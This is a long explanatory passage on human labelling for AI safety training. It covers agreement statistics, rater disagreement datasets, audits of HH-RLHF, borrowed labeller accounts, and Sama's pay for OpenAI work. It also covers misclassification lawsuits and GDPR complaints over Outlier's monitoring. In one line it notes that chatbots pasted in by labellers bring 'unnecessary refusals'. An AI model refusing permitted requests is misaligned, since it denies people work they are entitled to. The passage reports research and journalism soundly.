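A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *C* is the agreement expected if each side kept its overall share of each label but assigned the labels at random. In the example, 99.83% of items are truly harmless and the labeller marks every item "harmless", so *C* is 0.9983 × 1 = 0.9983. *A* is also 0.9983, which makes kappa 0.

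A better labeller might find 12 of the 17 hateful items and wrongly flag 5 harmless ones. Plain agreement rises only from 99.83% to 99.90%, but kappa rises to 0.71.

Kappa also depends heavily on how common the harmful items are. A labeller who catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a kappa of about 0.05 in a sample where 0.17% of items are harmful. The same labeller has a kappa of 0.85 in a queue where 40% are harmful, like the ones OpenAI built with active learning. A vendor could therefore report either figure for the same labeller, and neither is very informative without the share of harmful items.

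### How OpenAI audited its classifier's labels

Markov and colleagues found that checking randomly chosen items was inefficient, because nearly all of them were harmless and plain agreement was high whatever the labellers did. For each category, they instead selected 20 items:

- 10 that labellers had marked as undesired, to find false alarms;
- 10 that the current model scored above 50%, to find harmful items that labellers had missed.

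An OpenAI auditor then labelled these items, and the researchers treated the auditor's answers as the truth. They summarised the result as an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the auditor agrees with 8 of the 10 undesired labels. Of the 10 items the model marked as suspicious, the auditor considers 9 harmful, and the labellers had flagged 6 of those 9. The labellers then have 14 correct flags, 2 false alarms and 3 misses. Their precision is 14/16, their recall 14/17 and their F1 score 0.85. A labeller who never flags anything scores 0. OpenAI scored each category separately and learned where labellers needed retraining.

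OpenAI also used models to look for old labelling mistakes. The researchers periodically split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. They flagged every item where the model disagreed with the existing label, then audited a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, labellers judged all the flagged items again. If 2,000 items were flagged and an audit of 100 found 25 mistakes, the rule would not require this, and several hundred wrong labels could remain.

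Neither check can find a mistake that everyone shares. If labellers and the model both overlook a coded insult, it appears in neither group of ten. If labellers consistently mislabel a phrase, both halves of the training set will contain the mistake and both models will learn it.

The auditors also applied OpenAI's own policy, so a high F1 score shows only that labellers followed that policy. The Sama labeller mentioned earlier asked whether a story that began without consent was sexual violence. If OpenAI's auditors had classed it as ordinary erotica, labelling it as sexual violence would have lowered her score.

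### Agreement about chat replies

Chance agreement is easier to estimate when labellers compare two replies, because two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. The table gives the agreement rates that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2022. The kappa values are rough conversions of those rates that ignore ties and assume each reply was equally likely to be chosen.

| Who was compared | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
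|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers with one another | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| A separate group of labellers, whose judgements OpenAI did not use for training | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's researchers with its crowd workers | About 63% | 0.26 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they do not show that OpenAI's labellers were better. Anthropic compared its crowd workers with researchers and had deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined. Many pairs of replies are also nearly equal in quality, so careful people will often disagree about which is better.

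### How labels vary with the labeller

Most labelling projects collect only three to five judgements of each item, which is too few to compare groups of people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides far more per item, for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one of its two collections, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers from four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups.

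Each person answered 16 safety questions on subjects such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made that person's verdict "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 people for poor-quality work, which left 104 verdicts on every conversation. A third of all the verdicts were "unsafe". In the other collection, people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, 60 to 70 times each.

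In-house safety experts also judged the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts considered 30% of the conversations unsafe when most of the crowd did not, and the reverse was true for 4%. A developer who audited the crowd against these experts would have counted about 119 majority verdicts as mistakes. Some probably were, since experts may recognise a danger that others miss. But the same experts also define the guidelines for raters, so they were partly applying their own rules.

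Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both collections. They give the example of a user who suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

At those rates, a majority vote of three randomly chosen Black raters would label it unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White raters. What a classifier learned from the label would therefore depend on which three people were working that day.

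One striking example may not represent the average conversation. Across the full data, Homan and colleagues found that race and gender often mattered in combination, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Comparing only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, could miss this. The researchers also found Indigenous raters especially sensitive to severe harm, but some groups were very small, and this one had only ten people.

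For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples designed to match the British and American populations. Each person completed a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots, some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made a reply good.

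Participants broadly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided over whether it should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average. The sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

The group of 123 raters in DICES all judged the same conversations, so their disagreements must come from differences between the raters. PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, so one group might give lower scores because it had stricter tastes or asked harder questions. PRISM is better, though, for finding out what different people want to ask.

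### When disagreement is a mistake

One way to separate careless answers from sincere opinions is to check whether people score the same reply consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for PRISM participants who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello".

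The researchers also studied a collection called PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. When two requests meant the same thing, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

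Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, so Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters make the combined labels too permissive. The link between strictness and consistency may come partly from the scale, because someone who gives almost every request 100 has little opportunity to contradict themselves and will look both strict and consistent. The researchers have not tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

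Repeating questions can miss differences in how labellers interpret a word. One labeller may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a consistency test, so the developer would have to ask them what they meant or write a clearer definition.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and remove raters for holding a minority view. Homan's team excluded 31 raters as unreliable. They looked for people who worked unusually fast or slowly, repeatedly gave the same answer, or disagreed with others unusually often, and then checked each case by hand. Speed and repetition are decent evidence of carelessness, but frequent disagreement is weaker evidence because a Black rater in a mostly White group might have good reasons to disagree.

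Whether an answer is wrong also depends on the purpose of the label. If a labeller departs from a rule because they sincerely reject it, their answer is an error under prescriptive guidelines, but it is what the developer wants in descriptive labelling, which collects labellers' own views.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that distressing work may shift labellers' preferences, perhaps in the same direction for everyone working under the same conditions. Averaging their labels might therefore not remove the error. They make five predictions and propose a pilot study, but have no results yet. Some of the predictions can be tested only with data that companies keep private.

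### Audits of released preference data

HH-RLHF is the most heavily audited preference dataset. It contains roughly 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic released from its 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness. By 2024 people had downloaded it at least 109,200 times and used it to train more than 156 models, so its mistakes have spread well beyond Anthropic.

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, asked which human values the data contained. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items into seven groups of values. In a trial on 200 items, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. About 68% of the items concerned practical information or general knowledge, and only 3% concerned justice and the rights of people or animals. The team also found preferred replies that were plainly bad, including one that went along with a request to make society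 worse for women.

They then trained a classifier to sort the whole collection. It found almost the same mix of values in the replies labellers chose as in those they rejected. Justice and rights, for example, made up 1.76% of both. A reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, so these figures mostly describe what people talked about, not what labellers preferred. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each conversation. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical until the final reply, so in many cases the classifier may never have reached the part that differed.

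Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied how the two replies in each comparison differed. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to break the differences into 32 recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

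The same behaviour could make a reply more likely to win in one collection and less likely to win in another. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a public website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing lowered that chance by 31 points. Developers often mix several collections, so they may be training a model both to refuse and to fulfil the same kind of request.

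HH-RLHF's labellers also disliked replies that expressed uncertainty or avoided a direct answer. A chatbot trained on their choices could learn to sound confident when it should not. These correlations may not explain why the labellers chose as they did, but a reward model can still learn from them.

Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which users had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on the altered votes raised this to 46.2% without making the model noticeably worse at other tasks. Many of the voters probably wanted the answer they chose, so their votes were not necessarily mistakes. The researchers overruled them in favour of a safety policy, which a developer may reasonably do as long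 as it does not still call the result its users' preferences.

Newer audits use AI models to look for individual wrong labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how likely each HH-RLHF label was, first with no example and then after seeing a similar labelled pair. They flagged a label if similar pairs changed the estimate unusually sharply. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

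Gemini judged 32.4% of the flagged labels and 14.9% of a random sample of 1,490 to be wrong. In some of these cases, labellers had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Song and colleagues did not ask people to check Gemini's judgements, but they did give suspect pairs from the test set to models from Meta and Anthropic. All three models agreed on only 48% of these pairs, and they confirmed only 38 of the 191 errors Gemini had found there. Despite the many apparent mistakes, correcting the training labels raised a model's accuracy on the full test set only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%.

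*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, compared with Gemini's figure of 15% for the random sample. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers disagreed on a similar share of comparisons, 37%, in 2022. There is no agreed standard for a correct preference, so neither 15% nor 39% should be taken as the collection's true error rate.

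### Four people audit a labelling scenario

Members of an affected group may suggest checking for errors that other auditors would not think of. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 16 queer participants examined four invented AI systems. Four of the participants spent 30 minutes on a scenario in which workers label toxic and hateful content to train moderation models.

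They expected labellers unfamiliar with queer culture to mark drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful while accepting similar heterosexual material. They also objected to having only the labels "harmful" and "not harmful", and recommended labels that record several aspects of each item. They pointed out that queer labellers would have to read hatred aimed at people like themselves, often without being able to discuss it safely.

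This was a very small audit of a hypothetical system, so it identified possible problems without measuring any. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI, and the organisers did not compare their findings with those of an ordinary audit. The concern about labellers unfamiliar with the material is plausible, given how many inoffensive pages about gay people the C4 blocklist removed. A developer could test it with little effort by adding matched items to the queue, such as reviews of a drag show and of a heterosexual cabaret act, and comparing the labels.

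### Pasted answers and borrowed accounts

Labellers can also get their answers from a chatbot. In 2023 a team led by Veniamin Veselovsky paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a detector for machine-written text, the team estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use a language model and made using one harder, for example by disabling copy and paste.

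Both studies are old and neither involved safety labels, so they cannot show how common the practice is in that work now. If a labeller pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer pays for human judgement but gets another model's tendencies, including its unnecessary refusals. Chatbot use is harder to detect in comparisons than in written answers, because a labeller who asks a chatbot which reply is better submits only a click. Agreement statistics would make the problem worse, because two labellers who consult the same chatbot will agree very often and look like the most reliable people on the project.

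A developer may also be wrong about who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a trade in accounts on Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through an account registered in Spain or Canada. The account's owner takes a share of the earnings, and the worker hides their location by routing the connection through a home internet address in the country where the account is registered.

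The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. One of them posed as a Spanish resident, and a man with a Kenyan phone number asked for help opening an account. He said he got ten such accounts ready for work each day. The reporters also paid $100 for an account and received nothing. They then advertised for people to work on an account under a false name, and six Kenyans replied. One said a Canadian owner already gave him 50% of the earnings, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

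Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were doing the work themselves. AlgorithmWatch found that a market for accounts exists, though some of the sellers are swindlers, and did not estimate how many labels come from borrowed accounts.

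Such labels are not necessarily bad. One of the Kenyan workers said that accounts were suspended for poor work, and a skilled person in Nairobi may judge a reply better than the account's owner would. But the developer is misled about where its data comes from. A company that pays for Spanish labellers to learn what offends people in Spain may get someone else's guess. If one person runs several accounts, a developer could also mistake that person's repeated opinion for independent agreement. The reporters also saw accounts for sale for Prolific, the platform PRISM used to recruit its participants, though nothing suggests that this affected PRISM.

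### Who can audit closed data

The preference data behind the leading commercial chatbots is mostly private. Researchers can test the finished product, as Hartmann's team did with moderation services, but they cannot tell from a biased result whether the labels, the filters or the pretraining text caused it.

Regulators have more power. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they obtained and selected their training data and how they looked for bias in it. The European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Commission could plausibly ask for a sample of labels, but developers do not have to submit labels routinely or publish what it receives. Data protection authorities can demand access to personal data, but they check whether a company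 used it lawfully, not whether a labeller judged it correctly.

Courts can also order access. In the New York Times' copyright case, OpenAI let the publishers' experts use computers it controlled to search its training data for copied articles. Confidentiality rules limit what the experts may reveal. Companies can also invite outside evaluators, but they negotiate what the evaluators may see and publish.

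A developer could allow a useful check without releasing its whole collection. If it released 500 randomly chosen items with each labeller's answer, and outsiders judged 15% of the labels wrong, the estimate for the full collection would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The developer would first have to remove personal details and withhold the most dangerous material. It would also have to let someone else choose the sample, because outsiders could not otherwise know that it was random.

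## Who employs the labellers, what they are paid and how they are monitored

Developers buy most of their labels through data vendors. Some vendors employ people in offices, often in poorer countries, and others pay freelancers through an online platform. Hourly pay ranges from less than $2 in Kenya to more than $85 for some specialists. Freelancers can choose their hours, but they usually have no guaranteed work or sick pay, and the platform may record their screens. Courts and regulators in the United States and Europe are now examining the pay and the monitoring.

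### The Sama contracts

The best-documented example is Sama's work on OpenAI's harmful-content detector in 2021 and 2022. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. The figures are old, but vendors' contracts rarely become public in this much detail.

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided about three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work.

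Most of the workers were junior labellers, with a basic salary of about $170 a month. They also got a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. A junior labeller earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 by exceeding every target. The more senior quality analysts, who checked the labels, could earn up to $2 an hour.

Sama and OpenAI disputed parts of this account or denied responsibility for them.

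| Subject | Workers and documents | Companies' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | Sama: 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74, without saying which jobs paid the most |
| The $12.50 rate | Six to nine times what workers took home | Sama: the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders |
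| Targets and pay | Workers earned commission for speed and accuracy | OpenAI: it set no productivity targets, and Sama managed pay |
| Protection from the material | All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally | OpenAI: it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure |

The dispute over quotas matters because passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A labeller given 250 passages a shift would have had about two minutes for each, compared with almost eight minutes at 70. Most people take about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a labeller could have managed 250 only if most passages were short or she skimmed them.

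In February 2022 Sama also began a pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse.

Sama said that the agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI had added "some illegal categories" in later instructions. Sama ended the pilot and dismissed the staff who had not vetted the request properly. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they showed.

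Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early, and delivered the last labels in March. The company gave the images as its reason, but four employees said that managers had blamed an article by Perrigo about Sama's Facebook moderators, published on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

The cancellation spared the labellers further distressing text, but most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling Sama's managers that the project had been "a way to provide for our families". A vendor that ends harmful work to protect its staff also needs a plan for their wages.

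### The price of a label

A nine-hour shift cost OpenAI $112.50. Dividing this by the number of passages gives the price per passage, and a junior labeller's share is calculated the same way. The last row uses the lowest wage that Sama reported.

| Passages per shift | OpenAI paid per passage | Junior labeller took home per passage |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (workers' upper figure) | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| 150 (workers' lower figure) | $0.75 | $0.08 |
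| 70 (Sama's figure) | $1.61 | $0.19 |

On either account, junior labellers took home a little over a tenth of what OpenAI paid Sama. Sama had to pay for offices, taxes, benefits and supervisors from the rest. It did not publish a breakdown, so its profit margin is unknown.

OpenAI said that the contracts came to about $150,000 because they finished early. If Sama billed all of this by the hour, the money paid for 12,000 hours, enough for about 93,000 passages at the labelling rate Sama gave, or 200,000 to 333,000 at the rates the workers gave. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which seems to fit Sama's figure better but also fits the workers' figures if several people labelled each passage.

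Paying every labeller another $1.32 an hour for those 12,000 hours would have doubled the lowest wage. It would have added only about $16,000 to OpenAI's bill before any extra tax, about a tenth of what the company spent.

### Offices, gig platforms and specialists

Labelling offices like Sama's still exist. CBS News reported that outsourcing companies, mostly American, hire Kenyan workers for AI projects at $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax. Some contracts last a month, others a week or a few days. A labeller on such a contract has little incentive to complain about a disturbing task, because the vendor can decline to renew.

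Sama now labels images and video instead of text, so its current conditions say little about the people who label text for chatbots.

Gig platforms have no office and recruit almost anywhere. Scale AI's platform Outlier pays freelancers by the task to write prompts, rank answers and correct a model's mistakes. Reporters have found people trading Outlier accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton in England, who saw an advertisement for Outlier in December 2024. He was about to start a PhD in literature and wanted extra income.

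Other American raters work for outsourcing firms such as GlobalLogic. In 2025, its pay for Gemini raters started at about $16 an hour, or about $21 for those with specialist knowledge.

As chatbots improved, developers began to need people who could find mistakes in legal advice, medical answers or computer code. Mercor, a company that recruits such specialists, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average, though some of its general projects paid much less.

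| Work | Hourly pay | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labellers on Sama's OpenAI project, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $1.44 | After tax, by the workers' account |
| Kenyan labellers in the CBS News report | $1.50 to $2 | Before tax |
| Gemini raters at GlobalLogic, 2025 | From about $16 | Starting rate for generalists |
| Mercor contractors, 2025 | More than $85 | Company's average |

Safety training uses both the highest-paid and the lowest-paid workers in this table, so higher pay for specialists does not mean that conditions have improved for the people who read abuse.

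Some gig work also goes beyond judging text. Eastern Eye's *AI training under scrutiny as workers flag data scraping and ethical concerns* reports that contractors linked to Scale described tasks that involved collecting material from social media and handling sensitive personal data. If so, a freelancer could be gathering other people's posts for a developer while giving up her own privacy to the platform.

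### What American labellers report

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and in-depth interviews with 15. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, carried out the research with the advocacy group TechEquity. The respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

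About two-thirds of them also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earned the median wage for 29 hours and waited another eight without pay would average $11.76 an hour.

A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

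Some of the answers raise doubts about the quality of the labels as well as the jobs. Of the respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had enough training. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A tired or hurried worker might mark a long reply "safe" without reading the last paragraph, which could be the harmful one.

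The union wants better conditions for these workers, and the people who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than their colleagues. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points. The respondents also included people who rate search results, so the figures describe American data work in general more than safety labelling. They are still evidence that low pay and unpaid waiting are not confined to poor countries.

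*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, argues that large technology companies are responsible for the workers' poor terms. It describes data work as essential but largely precarious and invisible. The lawsuits usually name the vendor rather than the technology companies.

The union acknowledges in its report that workers value flexible and accessible work. A parent can label for two hours while a child is at school, and someone with a chronic illness can stop on a bad day. Scale says contributors' feedback is overwhelmingly positive and that they value flexible earnings. However, flexibility is worth much less when tasks run out. If tasks are available only from 3 a.m. until breakfast, the platform has more control over labellers' hours than they do.

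### Whether to compare pay with local wages

Vendors argue that people should compare a Kenyan labeller's pay with other Kenyan wages, not American ones. Sama has described its pay as fair for the region and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Developers could also move the work elsewhere if one country became expensive, and labellers there would lose their jobs.

Prices in Kenya were very roughly 40% of American ones at the time of the OpenAI contracts, so $1.32 an hour bought about as much as $3.30 would have in the United States. This was still less than half the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

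The pay was also low compared with other jobs in Nairobi. Kenya has no single minimum wage, but Perrigo found that the minimum for a receptionist in the city was $1.52 an hour. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sama, because the $1.52 is before tax and the labellers' $1.32 is after tax. But the labellers read descriptions of child abuse, and one would expect such work to pay clearly more than a receptionist's job.

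Naftali Wambalo, who has a mathematics degree and worked for Sama, objected to companies using Kenya's poverty as a reason to pay less than a job deserves, in Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions*. His argument is strongest where a developer can use a Kenyan's judgement exactly as it would use an American's, because the difference in pay then reflects the labeller's bargaining position more than the value of the work.

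A living wage is a better standard for pay than a legal minimum or an American salary. It is the amount a worker needs for food, housing and other basic costs in a particular place, so it reflects local prices without assuming that the local market wage is enough. Scale says it works to keep its rates at or above local living-wage standards. To check this, an outsider would need to know workers' earnings and total hours, including unpaid training and waiting.

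### How risk moves to the labeller

An employer normally has to pay a minimum wage and part of its workers' taxes, and often overtime and sick pay. An independent contractor runs her own business, at least in law, and receives only what the contract promises. She therefore loses income when she is ill, there are no tasks or the platform rejects her work.

A platform might offer $20 for a task it expects to take an hour. If a labeller first spends half an hour reading new guidelines and another half hour waiting for the task to appear, both unpaid, she earns $20 for two hours, or $10 an hour. If the platform then decides that her answer broke the guidelines and refuses to pay, she earns nothing, though the developer may still learn something from her answer.

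Subcontracting makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Scale AI's privacy policy for its own personnel excludes people who complete tasks as independent contractors of Smart Ecosystem, Inc. or its subsidiaries, and refers them to the policies of Outlier or another platform. A labeller could therefore use the Outlier website, have a contract with Smart Ecosystem, and produce data that Scale sells to a chatbot developer she has never dealt with.

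Each company can then say that another is responsible for the labellers. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for wages, but Sama had to pay them out of the rate OpenAI had agreed. Upwork, where OpenAI found some of its InstructGPT labellers, says the hiring business is responsible for classifying workers correctly.

Developers can no longer assume that hiring through a vendor will keep them out of court in the labeller's country. Former Facebook moderators in Kenya sued Meta as well as the outsourcing firms that had employed them, and Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the case against Meta could proceed. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

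Secrecy clauses make problems harder to discover. Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, since labellers may see unreleased models or users' private conversations. But a clause that bans any discussion of a project can stop a labeller from comparing rates with colleagues, describing her experience to a new employer or warning others about distressing material. Perrigo's four sources all spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

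American law protects most private-sector employees, but not independent contractors, when they discuss pay with one another. A narrower confidentiality clause could protect the model and the users while expressly allowing workers to discuss pay, safety and working conditions.

### Lawsuits over employment status in the United States

Calling someone a contractor in the contract does not settle the matter. California generally treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring company proves all of the following:

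- the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work;
- the work is outside the company's usual business;
- the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A vendor would probably struggle most with the second condition, because a company that sells labelled data can hardly claim that labelling is outside its usual business. It might argue that it only runs a marketplace where freelancers and clients meet. Detailed guidelines, time limits and screen monitoring would count against it under the first condition. A doctor who runs her own practice and rates medical answers on Sundays might meet the third condition more easily than a full-time labeller.

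Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, brought a class action against Scale in San Francisco. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleges that Scale wrongly classified workers as contractors and attracted them with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, after which an algorithm reduced or denied their pay. Clarkson Law Firm, which is behind the case, accuses Scale in *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers* of building its business on exploitation. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit.

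Another former Outlier worker, Amber Rogowicz, made similar claims. Scale said it had paid her fairly, that it had removed her for breaking its community guidelines, and that lawyers often copy earlier suits. Her lawyer replied that companies commonly attack the person who complains. Clarkson also sued Surge AI in 2025 on similar grounds.

The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale's practices in 2025. San Francisco's labour standards office then opened its own, covering city residents who had worked for Scale in the previous three years. The office enforces rules on sick leave, minimum wages and overtime, but according to Briefly's *Scale AI faces a new investigation into how it treats its workforce*, it did not say in its public notice which practices it was examining. Scale said it was cooperating and complied fully with the law.

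If the workers won, Scale might have to pay for waiting time and overtime, which would help people who depend on the platform. But it might also offer fixed shifts to fewer people, which would hurt those who label only occasionally. A ruling under California law would not help freelancers abroad, such as those in Nairobi.

### Europe's new rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive takes a similar approach to employment status. It covers online work such as labelling, as well as driving and food delivery, provided the platform uses automated systems to organise the work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

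If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law still determines what counts as direction and control, so a labeller in Vienna could be classified differently from one in Rome.

Other parts of the directive protect freelancers as well as employees. A platform may not collect data about people when they are neither working nor offering to work, process their private conversations, or try to infer their emotional state. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons when it refuses to pay for work. It must also let workers contact one another privately, which would be valuable for people who have never met a colleague.

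These protections apply to anyone who does platform work in the EU, even if the platform is based in San Francisco. They also cover people who work through an intermediary, so a chain of subcontractors should not weaken them. Most people in the labelling offices described above work outside the EU, so the protections do not cover them.

### How Outlier monitors its labellers

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR. Scale's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Each complaint is on behalf of one worker, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). Two went to Austria's regulator and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main office in the EU, so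 no single regulator takes the lead, and the four could reach different conclusions.

The complaints first allege that Outlier let outside companies track people while they worked. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. The French complaint alleges that one of these, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. Filings mentioned up to 19 trackers, and researchers said someone could replay a work session from such records.

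Workers also allegedly had to prove their identity repeatedly to a company called Persona, with images of their identity documents and video of their faces. Four asked Scale for copies of their personal data and say they received no answer, although the GDPR normally requires one within a month. Labellers who lose their accounts need these records to find out why.

Scale rejected the allegations as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it uses them to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. The figure of 900,000 does not show how many people Outlier tracked.

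Outlier's *Privacy Policy* states that the company automatically collects personal information with cookies, pixel tags and similar tools. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reports that the policy also allows the company to share personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing.

A separate tool records the labeller's screen on some projects. Scale's notice about it, dated August 2026, sets out these terms:

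| Subject | Scale's terms |
|---|---|
| Screen images | About one a minute; deleted after seven days unless selected for an investigation |
| Video | Sometimes; Scale may keep it for 90 days, with exceptions |
| What it can capture | Other browser tabs, notifications, personal content and information about other people |
| What it cannot capture | Webcam, microphone, or keystrokes that do not appear on the screen |
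| Possible consequences | Suspension or withheld pay after an automated detection, in severe cases from a single image |
| If the labeller refuses | No paid sessions on projects that require monitoring; other projects remain open |

A four-hour session would produce about 240 screenshots, any of which could include a message from the labeller's doctor if one was on screen at the time.

Some people who work for Scale use borrowed accounts or paste in a chatbot's answers, which gives Scale a reason for some form of identity check and perhaps some monitoring of paid sessions. It does not explain why an advertising network would need to know which page a labeller had open, so that part of the complaints looks stronger.

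Scale's public statement emphasised consent, but Popular AI found that the screen-monitoring notice gives legitimate interest as the legal basis, the same ground OpenAI uses for training on users' chats. This may be sensible, because European regulators generally doubt that people can consent freely when their pay depends on it. But Scale would then have to show that it could not catch fraud with fewer images or by recording only the task window. The advertising trackers would need a separate justification.

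Meta's stake in Scale makes the tracking more sensitive, because some of Scale's clients compete with Meta and might not want it to learn what their labellers are doing. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, and noyb says that Facebook was among the companies that received data from Outlier. This does not show that Meta used the data to learn about its competitors' work.

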